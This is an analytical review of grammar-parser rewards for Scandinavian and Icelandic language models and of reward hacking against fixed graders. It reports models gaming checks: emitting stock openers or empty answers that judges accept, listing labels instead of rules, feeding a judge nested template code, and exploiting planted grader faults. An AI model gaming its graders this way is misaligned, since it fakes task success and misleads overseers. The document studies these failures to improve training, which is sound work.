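The Icelandic reward uses Greynir's score $s$ instead of tree depth:

$$R(g) = 0.8\,(0.5 + 0.5\,c\,\bar{s}) + 0.2m$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average of $\sigma(s/50)$ over the parsed sentences, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $s = 50$ for every sentence, $\bar{s}$ is 0.73. A continuation with $c = 1$ and $m = 0.9$ then scores 0.87, and one with $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.85$ scores 0.72, so the gap is again about 0.16.

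A continuation with at least one valid sentence scores at least 0.5 under the Danish formula or 0.4 under the Icelandic one, while one with none scores −1. That gap is much larger than any difference among continuations that parse.

### From scores to pairs

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues took 20,000 sentences in each language and used the first four to six tokens of each as a prompt. The Danish sentences came from Wikipedia, the Icelandic from the MIM-GOLD corpus, and the Norwegian from web text. The model wrote $K$ continuations of each prompt, with $K = 16$ in an experiment on a smaller model. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the lower-scoring continuation whose score was closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, a rule that Xiao and colleagues tested on reward-model scores.

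With SAGA's rewards, this rule usually picks a complete failure if there are several. Suppose 5 of 16 continuations fail to parse and score −1, and the other 11 score about 0.85. The mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ is −1.44, and the failures are the closest candidates. In the paper's example, the rejected continuation scores −1 because it has a singular verb where the grammar requires a plural. About 30 percent of GPT-SW3's Icelandic continuations failed before training, so many prompts probably produced pairs like this.

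When only one continuation in a pair parses, the gap is at least 1.4, far above any threshold the researchers tried, so the filter can only affect pairs in which both parse. On the rest, SAGA mostly teaches the model to prefer text that parses.

The thresholds were 0.15 for Danish and Icelandic and 0.10 for Norwegian. The researchers trained on the remaining pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and the trained model wrote the continuations for the next round. The original model remained the reference. For Danish and Norwegian, they added the anchor with a weight of 0.05. This penalty applies when a chosen continuation becomes less likely than under the original model. The main Icelandic run had no anchor.

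### Results in three languages

The main measure is parse success, the share of continuations that contain at least one valid sentence. Stanza, another parser that never supplied a reward, is the independent evaluator. Native speakers also compared continuations from the original and trained models without knowing which was which.

| Language | Reward parser | Independent parser | Speakers preferring SAGA, without ties |
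|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, four rounds | 69.0% → 96.9% | 86.0% → 99.0% | 69% |
| Icelandic, one round | 70.4% → 88.7% | 75.8% → 80.3% | 80% |
| Norwegian, one round | 66.5% → 94.5% | 89.0% → 97.5% | 60% |

The Danish figure for the reward parser is an average over six random seeds, and the independent parser's figure comes from the model after two rounds. The Norwegian preference comes from an earlier version of the paper. The revised abstract reports a preference only for Danish and Icelandic.

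Parse success in Danish and Norwegian rose by far more than chance would explain, whether measured with spaCy or Stanza. But the researchers applied the same validity conditions to both parsers' trees. Checking with Stanza can therefore detect text that succeeds only because spaCy misparses it, but not text that exploits the conditions themselves. Parse success also rises if a model writes more sentences, because a continuation needs only one valid sentence to succeed. If each sentence independently has a 60 percent chance of being valid, adding a second sentence raises a continuation's chance of success from 60 to 84 percent.

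Human judgements do not share these weaknesses, though the samples were small. Three speakers compared each of 43 Icelandic pairs, preferring SAGA in 83 judgements and the original model in 21, with 25 ties. For the 44 Danish pairs, speakers preferred SAGA in 59 judgements and the original model in 27, with 46 ties, so they chose SAGA outright in only 45 percent of comparisons. The Danish raters also had low agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the preference for SAGA was statistically significant in both languages when the researchers counted each pair once.

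Danish raters also scored SAGA 0.70 points higher for grammar and 0.50 points higher for fluency on a five-point scale. In Norwegian the gains were only 0.12 for each, but the original model had already scored 4.70 for grammar. In Icelandic, fluency rose by 0.51 and grammar by 0.01.

One round of SAGA also raised the reward parser's success rate for three larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across these models and GPT-SW3, the gains were between 9 and 27 percentage points, except in Phi-4's Icelandic run, where the rate rose from 55.0 to 86.6 percent. The researchers flagged that run for reward hacking. GPT-SW3, the smallest of the four models, ended with the highest success rate in every language. The parser's score alone is not enough to conclude that the text improved.

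The training also affected text outside the original task. Swedish training that started from a Danish SAGA model reached 97.0 percent parse success, about the same as starting from the original model, with lower perplexity (29.7 compared with 41.7). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The training also raised parse success on a smaller Danish model's summaries of Wikipedia articles from 50.5 to 99.0 percent, though the model had not trained on summarising. This does not show whether the summaries were accurate.

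### Removing parts of the method

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed parts from the four-round Danish run one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The last column shows the gap between the two parsers, which they use to detect reward hacking.

| Danish run | Reward parser | Perplexity | Parser gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, one seed | 99.5% | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| No score-gap filter | 95.5% | 32.7 | 0.09 |
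| No diversity term | 98.5% | 32.5 | 0.22 |
| Pass-or-fail verdicts | 69.0% | 54.3 | 0.29 |

The first row makes the filter look more useful than it probably was. The full method's 99.5 percent came from an unusually good seed, and its average over six seeds was 96.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The run without a filter was 4.0 points below that seed but only 1.4 below the average. The run without a diversity term was above the average. The differences in perplexity are larger, but the researchers do not report how much perplexity varies between seeds.

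With pass-or-fail verdicts, diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.66, and 32.7 percent of four-token sequences were repeats. The full method also pairs many valid continuations with failures, so the difference probably comes from which valid continuations are chosen. The graded reward selects the most varied and complex of the continuations that parse. A pass-or-fail verdict scores them all equally, so a short repetitive sentence is as likely to be chosen as a good one.

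The evidence on the diversity term is less consistent. In another Danish run that used only the parser reward, the success rate fell to 61.0 percent, below that of the untrained model, and diversity fell from 0.903 to 0.831. The run above also lacked the diversity term, but its success rate was 98.5 percent. The term's effect must depend on other parts of the setup, such as the number of rounds or the starting model.

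After two rounds in Danish, the anchored model had a lower perplexity than the unanchored one (19.9 versus 26.8) but also a lower success rate (93.8 percent versus 98.3 percent). Another safeguard, a warm-up that fine-tunes the model on ordinary text before DPO with a KL penalty, improved the four-round Danish result. In Norwegian, however, it reduced the success rate from 94.5 percent to between 28.8 and 69.5 percent, and the weakest penalty gave the worst result.

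### The reward-hacking checks

Every trained model went through three automatic checks, and failing any one was enough to flag it:

- The gap between the reward parser and Stanza is above 0.20. The gap is the share of sentences the reward parser accepts minus Stanza's average quality score, $0.6c + 0.4d$.
- Lexical diversity is more than 0.10 below the original model's.
- More than 15 percent of four-token sequences are repeats.

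The run with pass-or-fail verdicts failed all three. The run without a diversity term failed on the parser gap, by 0.02.

The parser gap is hard to interpret because it subtracts a quality score from an acceptance rate. If both parsers accept every sentence and $d$ is 0.5, Stanza's quality score is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ and the gap is 0.20, even though the parsers never disagree. A large gap can therefore mean that the reward parser accepts bad sentences or that the model writes simple ones, and these problems call for different repairs. The researchers also do not report the gap for the original Danish and Norwegian models, so it's unclear whether training widened it.

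In Icelandic, the original model's gap was already 0.465 before training, because Stanza's Icelandic parser learned from a corpus of mostly historical texts. A threshold of 0.20 would flag every model, including the original. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged an Icelandic model if its success rate rose on Greynir and fell below the original model's on Stanza. This rule is close to the working definition of reward hacking, with Stanza standing in for the true reward.

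### Comparison with other training methods

The Icelandic experiments compare SAGA with three other methods that start from the same model. One is DPO on stored pairs of clean and deliberately corrupted sentences. The other two, GRPO and score-conditioned DPO (sDPO), are online methods that use Greynir's verdicts at every step. sDPO gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer has a high score.

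| Icelandic model | Greynir (reward) | Stanza (independent) | Meets the hacking rule | Flagged in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 75.8% | | |
| DPO on corrupted sentences | 59.7% | 76.5% | No | No |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% | Yes | Yes |
| sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% | Yes | Yes |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% | No | No |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% | Yes | No |
| SAGA, one round with anchor | 85.1% | 75.3% | Yes | No |

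The researchers conclude that the online methods exploited Greynir and that SAGA did not, but two versions of SAGA also meet their rule for exploitation. The two-round model scores 15.0 points above the original on Greynir and 3.8 below it on Stanza. The researchers interpret this result as saturation, a sign that one round was enough, yet they describe almost the same pattern in sDPO as gaming the reward.

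The anchored model meets the rule by only half a percentage point, or two prompts out of 400. This shows a weakness of the rule as much as of the model, because the rule ignores sampling error. With 400 prompts and success rates near 76 percent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3 points. A comparison on identical prompts can be more precise, but the paper's summary figures are not enough to calculate its standard error.

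By this standard, GRPO's fall of 1.0 point on Stanza is no evidence of harm. Its rise of 4.4 points on Greynir, measured on 200 prompts, is also only about one standard error, so GRPO may have learned almost nothing. sDPO is a better candidate for reward hacking, because its rise of 12.3 points on Greynir is clearly more than chance. However, its fall of 4.0 points on Stanza could be chance.

SAGA's gain of 4.5 points on Stanza is about 1.5 standard errors. Two more seeds support it, with the three runs averaging 79.1 percent, 3.3 points above the original model. The clearest differences are between runs. One round of SAGA scored 8.5 points higher than sDPO and 8.3 points higher than SAGA's second round.

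The online methods also scored lower than SAGA on the parser's own measure, which is another reason to doubt that they failed by exploiting the parser, since successful exploitation should produce a high reward. In tests on a smaller Icelandic model, GRPO reached a parse score of 0.623 after 4.8 hours, while SAGA reached 0.768 in 0.19 hours. Weak settings for the online methods could explain these results as well as overoptimisation could. The comparison shows that SAGA took less time and worked better with the settings tested, but not that online training on a parser is bound to fail.

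The Danish comparison supports the same conclusion as the Icelandic one. DPO, GRPO and sDPO all scored 88 percent or lower on Stanza, compared with 99 percent for SAGA, and two of the three failed the hacking checks.

### Whether the filter helped in Icelandic

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues credit part of SAGA's success to the filter on score gaps. But in their Icelandic sweep, which gave every setting the same computing time, the run with no filter scored best on Stanza.

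| Threshold $\delta$ | Anchor | Greynir | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.10 | Yes | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| 0.15 | Yes | 81.8% | 74.8% |
| 0.20 | Yes | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| 0.25 | Yes | 83.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 83.1% | 76.0% |

The runs at 0.10 and 0.15 also meet the Icelandic hacking rule, since both score below 75.8 percent on Stanza. The filtered runs show no steady trend, and their spread of 5.8 points is not surprising when each difference has a standard error of about 3 points. The reward formula also predicts a weak effect, because no threshold in the table can remove a pair whose rejected answer failed to parse.

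The filtered runs in the sweep averaged 76.4 percent, 4.4 points below the unfiltered run. This does not show that the filter did harm, because every filtered run also used the anchor. The anchor is the more likely cause, since it lowered the Stanza result by 5.0 points in the main comparison, where only the anchor changed. The filtered runs also required the chosen answer to score at least 0.30, but this should have made little difference, since any Icelandic continuation with a valid sentence scores at least 0.4.

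The fairest available comparison is between the main Icelandic run, which had a filter and no anchor, and the unfiltered run. The main run scored 80.3 percent on Stanza and 88.7 percent on Greynir, while the unfiltered run scored 80.8 and 85.6 percent. Both differences are within sampling error, and the main run used more computing time. An earlier version of the paper defended the filter by noting that DPO lowered the Greynir score to 59.7 percent and collapsed on summarisation. But that model learned from corrupted sentences it had not written, so its failure is weak evidence about filtering.

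The source of the pairs seems to matter more than the filter. The unfiltered run used the model's own continuations and improved on both parsers, while DPO on corrupted sentences lost 10.7 points on Greynir and barely moved on Stanza. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers aligned a Norwegian Bokmål model using reward models that were not fluent themselves, and native speakers assessed the results. Training on the model's own answers was crucial to fluency and worked better than fine-tuning on machine-translated or multilingual data.

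### What improved in the Icelandic text

The Icelandic case matters most for judging whether a parser can substitute for human preference, because Greynir is the only grader in the study that rejects errors of case and agreement. There is little independent evidence that these errors became rarer.

Stanza's Icelandic score does not measure whether nouns are in the right case. The validity conditions are the same as for Danish, so a sentence with a case error can pass if it has a main verb, a subject and five tokens. The rise from 75.8 to 80.3 percent indicates that complete clauses became more common.

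The researchers also used Stanza while developing the method, choosing the threshold, the anchor weight and the number of rounds by Stanza's Icelandic success rate on held-out prompts. They fixed these choices before calculating the final results, which limits the problem, but a configuration chosen using one parser may suit that parser in particular. If the main run is one of the three seeds, the other two averaged about 78.5 percent, so part of its lead was probably luck.

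The Icelandic evaluation corpus overlaps slightly in period with the training text, although the researchers describe the two as separate in both source and period. The corpus contains texts from every century from the 12th to the 21st, according to CLARIN-IS's *Icelandic Parsed Historical Corpus (IcePaHC)*, and Þorsteinsson and colleagues put the modern share at about 10 percent. A larger problem is that most of the corpus is old, which makes it a harsh and somewhat odd test of a model trained to write modern Icelandic.

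A third measure, the share of words that the inflection database BÍN recognises, rose by 0.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.059$). Greynir also looks up words in BÍN, so this measure is not fully independent evidence. It still gives some evidence that the model did not learn to invent words that fit any case, since that should have lowered the share.

Native speakers are the best judges of case errors, and they saw almost no change in grammar. The original model may have made too few errors for them to notice an improvement. When the language model Claude Fable 5 rated a separate set of 25 pairs, it gave the original model 4.28 out of 5 for grammar but only 2.60 for fluency. But that grammar score still leaves some room for improvement, and the explanation fits poorly with the researchers' view that most of the original model's parse failures were real grammatical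 errors. Many of the failures may have been fragments or unfinished clauses, which speakers would be more likely to mark down as awkward. In one example, the original model continued a sentence about a cultural office with a single word that repeats "policy", while SAGA wrote a full phrase about laws and regulations.

Training also lowered the model's score on nqii, an Icelandic question-answering test, where the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24.5 to 14.3 percent. A parser could not detect this decline because parsers do not check whether a sentence is true or answers a question. The speakers' ratings of grammar and fluency did not measure either of these things.

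The evidence best supports the claim that a parser's verdicts can improve short continuations without human preference labels. In Danish, both parsers' scores, the overall preference and the grammar ratings support it. In Norwegian, both parsers' scores also support it, but speakers noticed little difference. In Icelandic, speakers clearly preferred the trained model, mainly for its fluency, and the gain on the independent parser is probably real but small.

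The study gives much weaker evidence that filtering and offline training protected the model from reward hacking. Testing the filter would require runs with and without it, using the same anchor setting, computing budget and set of seeds. Testing the grammar claim would require Icelandic speakers to mark individual case and agreement errors in text from both models, because preferences and overall ratings do not show which errors have disappeared.

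## What exploitation of a fixed grader looks like

The Icelandic experiments don't clearly show whether any model exploited the parser, because most of the drops in score on the independent parser were within sampling error. Other experiments have produced exploits that are obvious from the text. They also show that many grading errors, even frequent ones, never turn into exploits.

### Formatting that pleases the scorer

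Many graders prefer certain formatting regardless of what the answer says. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had graders compare answers containing a pattern, such as bold text, with the same answers after the pattern was removed, using 200 pairs for each pattern. A grader that ignored formatting would choose each version half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time, the one with emojis 86.75 percent and the one with a list 75.75 percent. One reward model chose bold text 95.5 percent of the time but emojis only 15 percent, so the formatting that earns a higher score depends on the grader.

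In the preference data that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, human raters also favoured bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4. They did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

A little biased data can create such a preference. Adding 0.7 percent of pairs that favoured bold text raised a reward model's preference for it from 57.5 to 88 percent. The researchers then trained language models using a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. One model was trained with DPO on stored answers to 60,000 prompts. Another was trained on the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with fresh answers in each round. After one round, the second model used bold text and lists about as often as the first, and its use of them increased in later rounds. PPO, an online method, also produced more of this formatting than DPO on stored answers.

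This supports the earlier argument that repeated grading gives a model more chances to exploit a fault. However, the researchers also replaced the reference model after each round, which by itself strengthens whatever the reward favours.

Formatting is a mild exploit, since the content may still be good. Padding is similar, and models learned it from graders that did not penalize extra citations.

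### Openers and empty answers

Some judging models accept stock openers and single symbols as correct answers, as the earlier error rates show, and a model in training can learn to write nothing else. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given each question and its reference answer and only had to decide whether the response matched. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that 94 percent of its outputs were eventually "Thought Process:".

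Zhao and colleagues then gave such responses to several judges. On questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" 67 percent of the time and a single space about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 29 and 9 percent of the time, and Claude 4 accepted each less than 1 percent of the time.

A model can quickly learn to give empty answers if the grader accepts them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes 20 training runs on mathematics in which a judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs, 11,594 of them empty. In one run, the model wrote coherent solutions until about step 150. Its answers then shortened rapidly, and by step 170 it was producing empty strings.

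### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a strictly logical checker, with no judging model, can be exploited. Each puzzle describes some trains, the features of their cars, and which trains go east. The task is to write a general rule as a short logic program, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the program on the puzzle's trains and compares the results with the correct directions.

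A program that only lists the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east") passes this check even though it contains no rule. Some models disguised the list as a rule, writing that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars, each of which belongs to only one train.

To detect both versions, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and left everything else unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They gave 1,000 puzzles to each of a range of models:

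| Model | Lists that passed the original check |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral models | 0 |

About nine in ten of the lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. OLMo-3.1 underwent reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo-3. Helff and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes the behaviour, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, so the comparison between model families is only suggestive.

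Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames the objects. With the original checker, the training reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, but each result comes from a single run on one kind of puzzle.

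### Text that overloads a soft check

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that is almost the opposite of an empty answer. The benchmark tests software agents in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and other apps. Its grader compares an agent's actions with a reference solution. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a judging model checks free text, such as the wording of a message, less strictly.

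When the researchers used this grader as a reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only graded action is the message giving the user the answer. In one case, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent's message introduced the answer but gave a long string of nested template code instead of a name, and the judging model accepted it. The code in such messages became more complex as training continued. The exploit stopped when the researchers added a check on message style, which they applied identically to every task.

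A model that can modify its grader can also tamper with the tests or the scoring code instead of doing the task.

### Which errors grow

All these graders had faults before training began, but a fault does not always lead to an exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which faults matter by planting them in a perfect grader. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 500 steps with each fault and measured accuracy on new problems.

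| Fault in the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
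| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false rejections did limited damage. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

False positives that the models could trigger did much more harm. With the 10 percent tolerance, nearly every answer was passing by about step 50, so most groups of answers had identical scores, the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy plateaued. Restricting the tolerance to one side of the correct answer made the result worse, even though the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

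The two trigger words led to different results because the models learned more than the words themselves. With "certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the problem as usual, usually correctly. With "python", they stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote a piece of code followed by an invented output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage that a perfect grader would give each one, and average the results. A negative value means that answers with the trigger are worse than the model's other answers. They then trained the OLMo model with 51 different three-word triggers, including these four:

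| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model just repeated the prompt, which contained the phrase. Rare triggers that occurred with bad answers tended to disappear, and training continued almost normally. Triggers that occurred with good answers spread even when they were rare, because training on correct answers also made the triggers more common.

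The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a reward. When "python" earned one only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the trigger, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a perfect grader.

A simple model explains much of this. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, slightly above 1. Let $x$ be the share of answers that contain the trigger, $f$ the probability that such an answer passes, and $a$ the probability that any other answer passes. Then

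$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\, x(1-x)(f-a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. While the trigger is rare, its growth is proportional to how often the model produces it and how much more it earns than an ordinary answer. If ordinary answers pass 20 percent of the time, a trigger that always works has an advantage of 0.8, and one that works half the time has an advantage of 0.3. The second trigger grows at first, but it starts to shrink once the model gets more than half of the problems right by ordinary means. This is probably why the models in the experiment ignored it.

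### Predicting the first exploit

The same reasoning can predict which exploit will come first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) with 14 empty patterns that judging models often accept, such as "Thought process:" or a single opening bracket. They measured how often the model produced each pattern before training and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates together, then by the 256 answers in each update, gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per update.

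Models exploited the judge in 12 of 36 training runs with seven different judges. In all 12, the first pattern to become common was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the runs, so testing the judge alone would have failed to identify it in the other 6. No pattern became common if it began with fewer than about two expected rewards per update.

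These results also help explain the earlier finding that a judge can become more accurate yet easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted a lone bracket on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

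All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the untrained model was right about 17 percent of the time. Problems with a starting accuracy of 76 percent produced none, even with the same judges. GRPO's normalisation helps to explain this, because it gives an exploit the largest advantage when no other answer in the group passes. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, but if six pass, each has an advantage of 0.58.

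In several runs, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one to spread. Once the first exploit makes up most of the answers in a group, another answer must pass more often than that exploit to gain anything.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to their 1.5-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, because it had produced one in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without this step, no pattern became common within 300 updates. The experiment therefore predicts which known pattern will become most common, but not how often an ordinary model will find one. An exploit like the template code in Gaia2 would also be hard to predict, since nobody would have thought to list it in advance.

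### Why some accepted errors spread and others fade

The simple growth model does not explain why so few answers were correct after training in the "reason step by" experiment. In that model, if a trigger always passes, training multiplies the probabilities of answers with the trigger and of correct answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. Before training, about 13 percent of answers contained the phrase and about 16 percent were correct. A constant ratio would have left roughly half of the final answers correct, but only 2 percent were.

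Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why a constant ratio is the natural expectation and why real training departs from it. They begin with the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With a pass-or-fail grader, every accepted answer gets the same weight. For two accepted answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

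Suppose 20 percent of the reference model's answers are correct and 5 percent are wrong but accepted by the grader. At the optimum, 80 percent of accepted answers are correct, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training removes the rejected answers and leaves the ratio of correct to wrong answers among the accepted ones unchanged. On this account, a model's exploits come from the reference model, and training does not make them more common relative to correct answers.

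Real training does not jump to this optimum. It takes many small steps, and all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one prompt changes the model's answers to others. Consider a wrong answer that the grader accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. If $V$ is the overall pass rate, the wrong answer has an advantage of $1 - V$ (before dividing by the standard deviation) where it passes and $-V$ where it fails. Let $w_i$ be the influence of prompt $i$, which depends on how often the model writes the wrong answer there and how far the update carries over to other prompts. The total push on the wrong answer is then

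$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i(1-V) \;-\; \sum_{\text{rejected}} w_i V \;=\; W(u - V)$$

where $W$ is the sum of all the weights and $u$ is the share of that weight on prompts where the wrong answer passes. Training tends to amplify the answer if $u$ is above the pass rate and to suppress it if $u$ is below.

For example, a model might write the same wrong answer equally often on 64 prompts, each with a pass rate of 50 percent. If the grader accepts the answer on 16 of them, $u - V$ is −0.25 and training makes the answer less common. If the grader accepts it on all 64, $u - V$ is +0.5 and training makes it more common. The pass rate rises during training, which lowers $u - V$, so an error can spread at first and fade later. The formula indicates only a tendency, because it assumes equal pass rates on all prompts and leaves out other effects of shared parameters that were about as large in the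 experiments.

### The 64-prompt experiment

To test the idea, Li, Pandey and Chen used a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The 64 prompts were multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the grader accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many prompts had the same planted answer, which left the grader's false positive rate unchanged.

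Before training, the model was right 44 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of its accepted answers were wrong. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97.4 percent. When all 64 prompts had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 percent on average and accuracy at 84 percent.

The researchers then gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so the prompts no longer shared parameters. With separate copies, the number of prompts with the same wrong answer made almost no difference. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the effect.

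Whether training amplifies a shared error depends on the settings. In the run above, the average share rose only slightly, and it fell in five of the ten seeds. With triple the learning rate, it rose in every seed, by 60 points on average. GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar rise of 66 points. A KL penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of answers, as the theory predicts, but also preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

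The last experiment compared two ways of repairing a grader that accepted two wrong answers for each of 64 prompts. One wrong answer was the same for every prompt, and the other was unique to its prompt. One patch removed the shared error from all 64 prompts and the other removed the unique errors, so each fixed 64 mistakes.

| Learning rate | Accuracy advantage of removing the shared error |
|---|---|
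| 0.001 | 8 points |
| 0.003 | 38 points |

An ordinary audit would rate the two patches equally. The training score would not distinguish them either, since the average reward was at least 0.973 with both. Shared parameters explain only part of the difference. A model with separate parameters for each prompt still had a gap of 6 points, because the untrained model did not produce the two kinds of error equally often. At the lower learning rate, this imbalance accounts for most of the difference.

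The experiment is also far from ordinary training. The researchers planted the errors, and a shared error had to be an identical string. In a large language model, a shared error would more often be the same kind of mistake, such as listing labels, with different text on each prompt.

### Evidence that imperfect graders are good enough

Other studies find that models learn well from graders that make many mistakes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, while correct rewards brought it to 75.9 percent. In another experiment, reversing the results for up to 15 percent of answer groups lowered the score by no more than 2 points.

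Noise is more harmful when it affects answers individually. In the second of these experiments, reversing the rewards of 10 percent of individual answers reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The training method also matters. Another study, which used a KL penalty but no ratio clipping (a limit on the size of each update), reported losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors.

Some of the reassuring results are also open to doubt. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on the same mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model had probably seen the test before, because it could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when shown the first 60 percent of each. If a model can improve on a test without any useful reward, its tolerance of bad rewards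 on that test is weak evidence that such rewards are harmless. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model.

Zhang's comparison of the original MBPP tests with a larger set is the best evidence about naturally occurring errors. Zhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which rules out choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Two groups of models, with five random seeds each, trained on the same 250 programming tasks and differed only in which tests supplied the reward.

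The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but lowered the score on unseen tasks by only 0.2 points. The likely upper limit of this drop was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The result cannot be due to a KL penalty keeping the model close to the original, because training used none.

The models seem to have kept old mistakes rather than learned to exploit the tests. Before training, they already wrote the same wrong programs that later earned rewards. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of a deliberate trick. Zhang found a similar pattern in two other model families. The share of rewards going to wrong programs stayed flat in two of the three families and fell in the third, and it did not grow when a run was extended to 800 steps.

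### How far the type of error explains the disagreement

Separating the errors by type reconciles most of these results. Random errors reward no particular behaviour, so they mainly slow training down. A weak test suite always accepts the same wrong program, but that program usually passes on only one task, so learning it helps the model little on others. In contrast, "Thought process:", a list of labels or the word "python" can earn reward on almost every prompt, so every update makes the same behaviour more common.

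Li, Pandey and Chen hypothesize that this difference explains why earlier studies disagree, but nobody has measured $u$ for a real language model and grader. Zhang's results also only partly fit the theory, which predicts that training suppresses errors specific to one task. In two of Zhang's three model families, those errors stayed at the same level.

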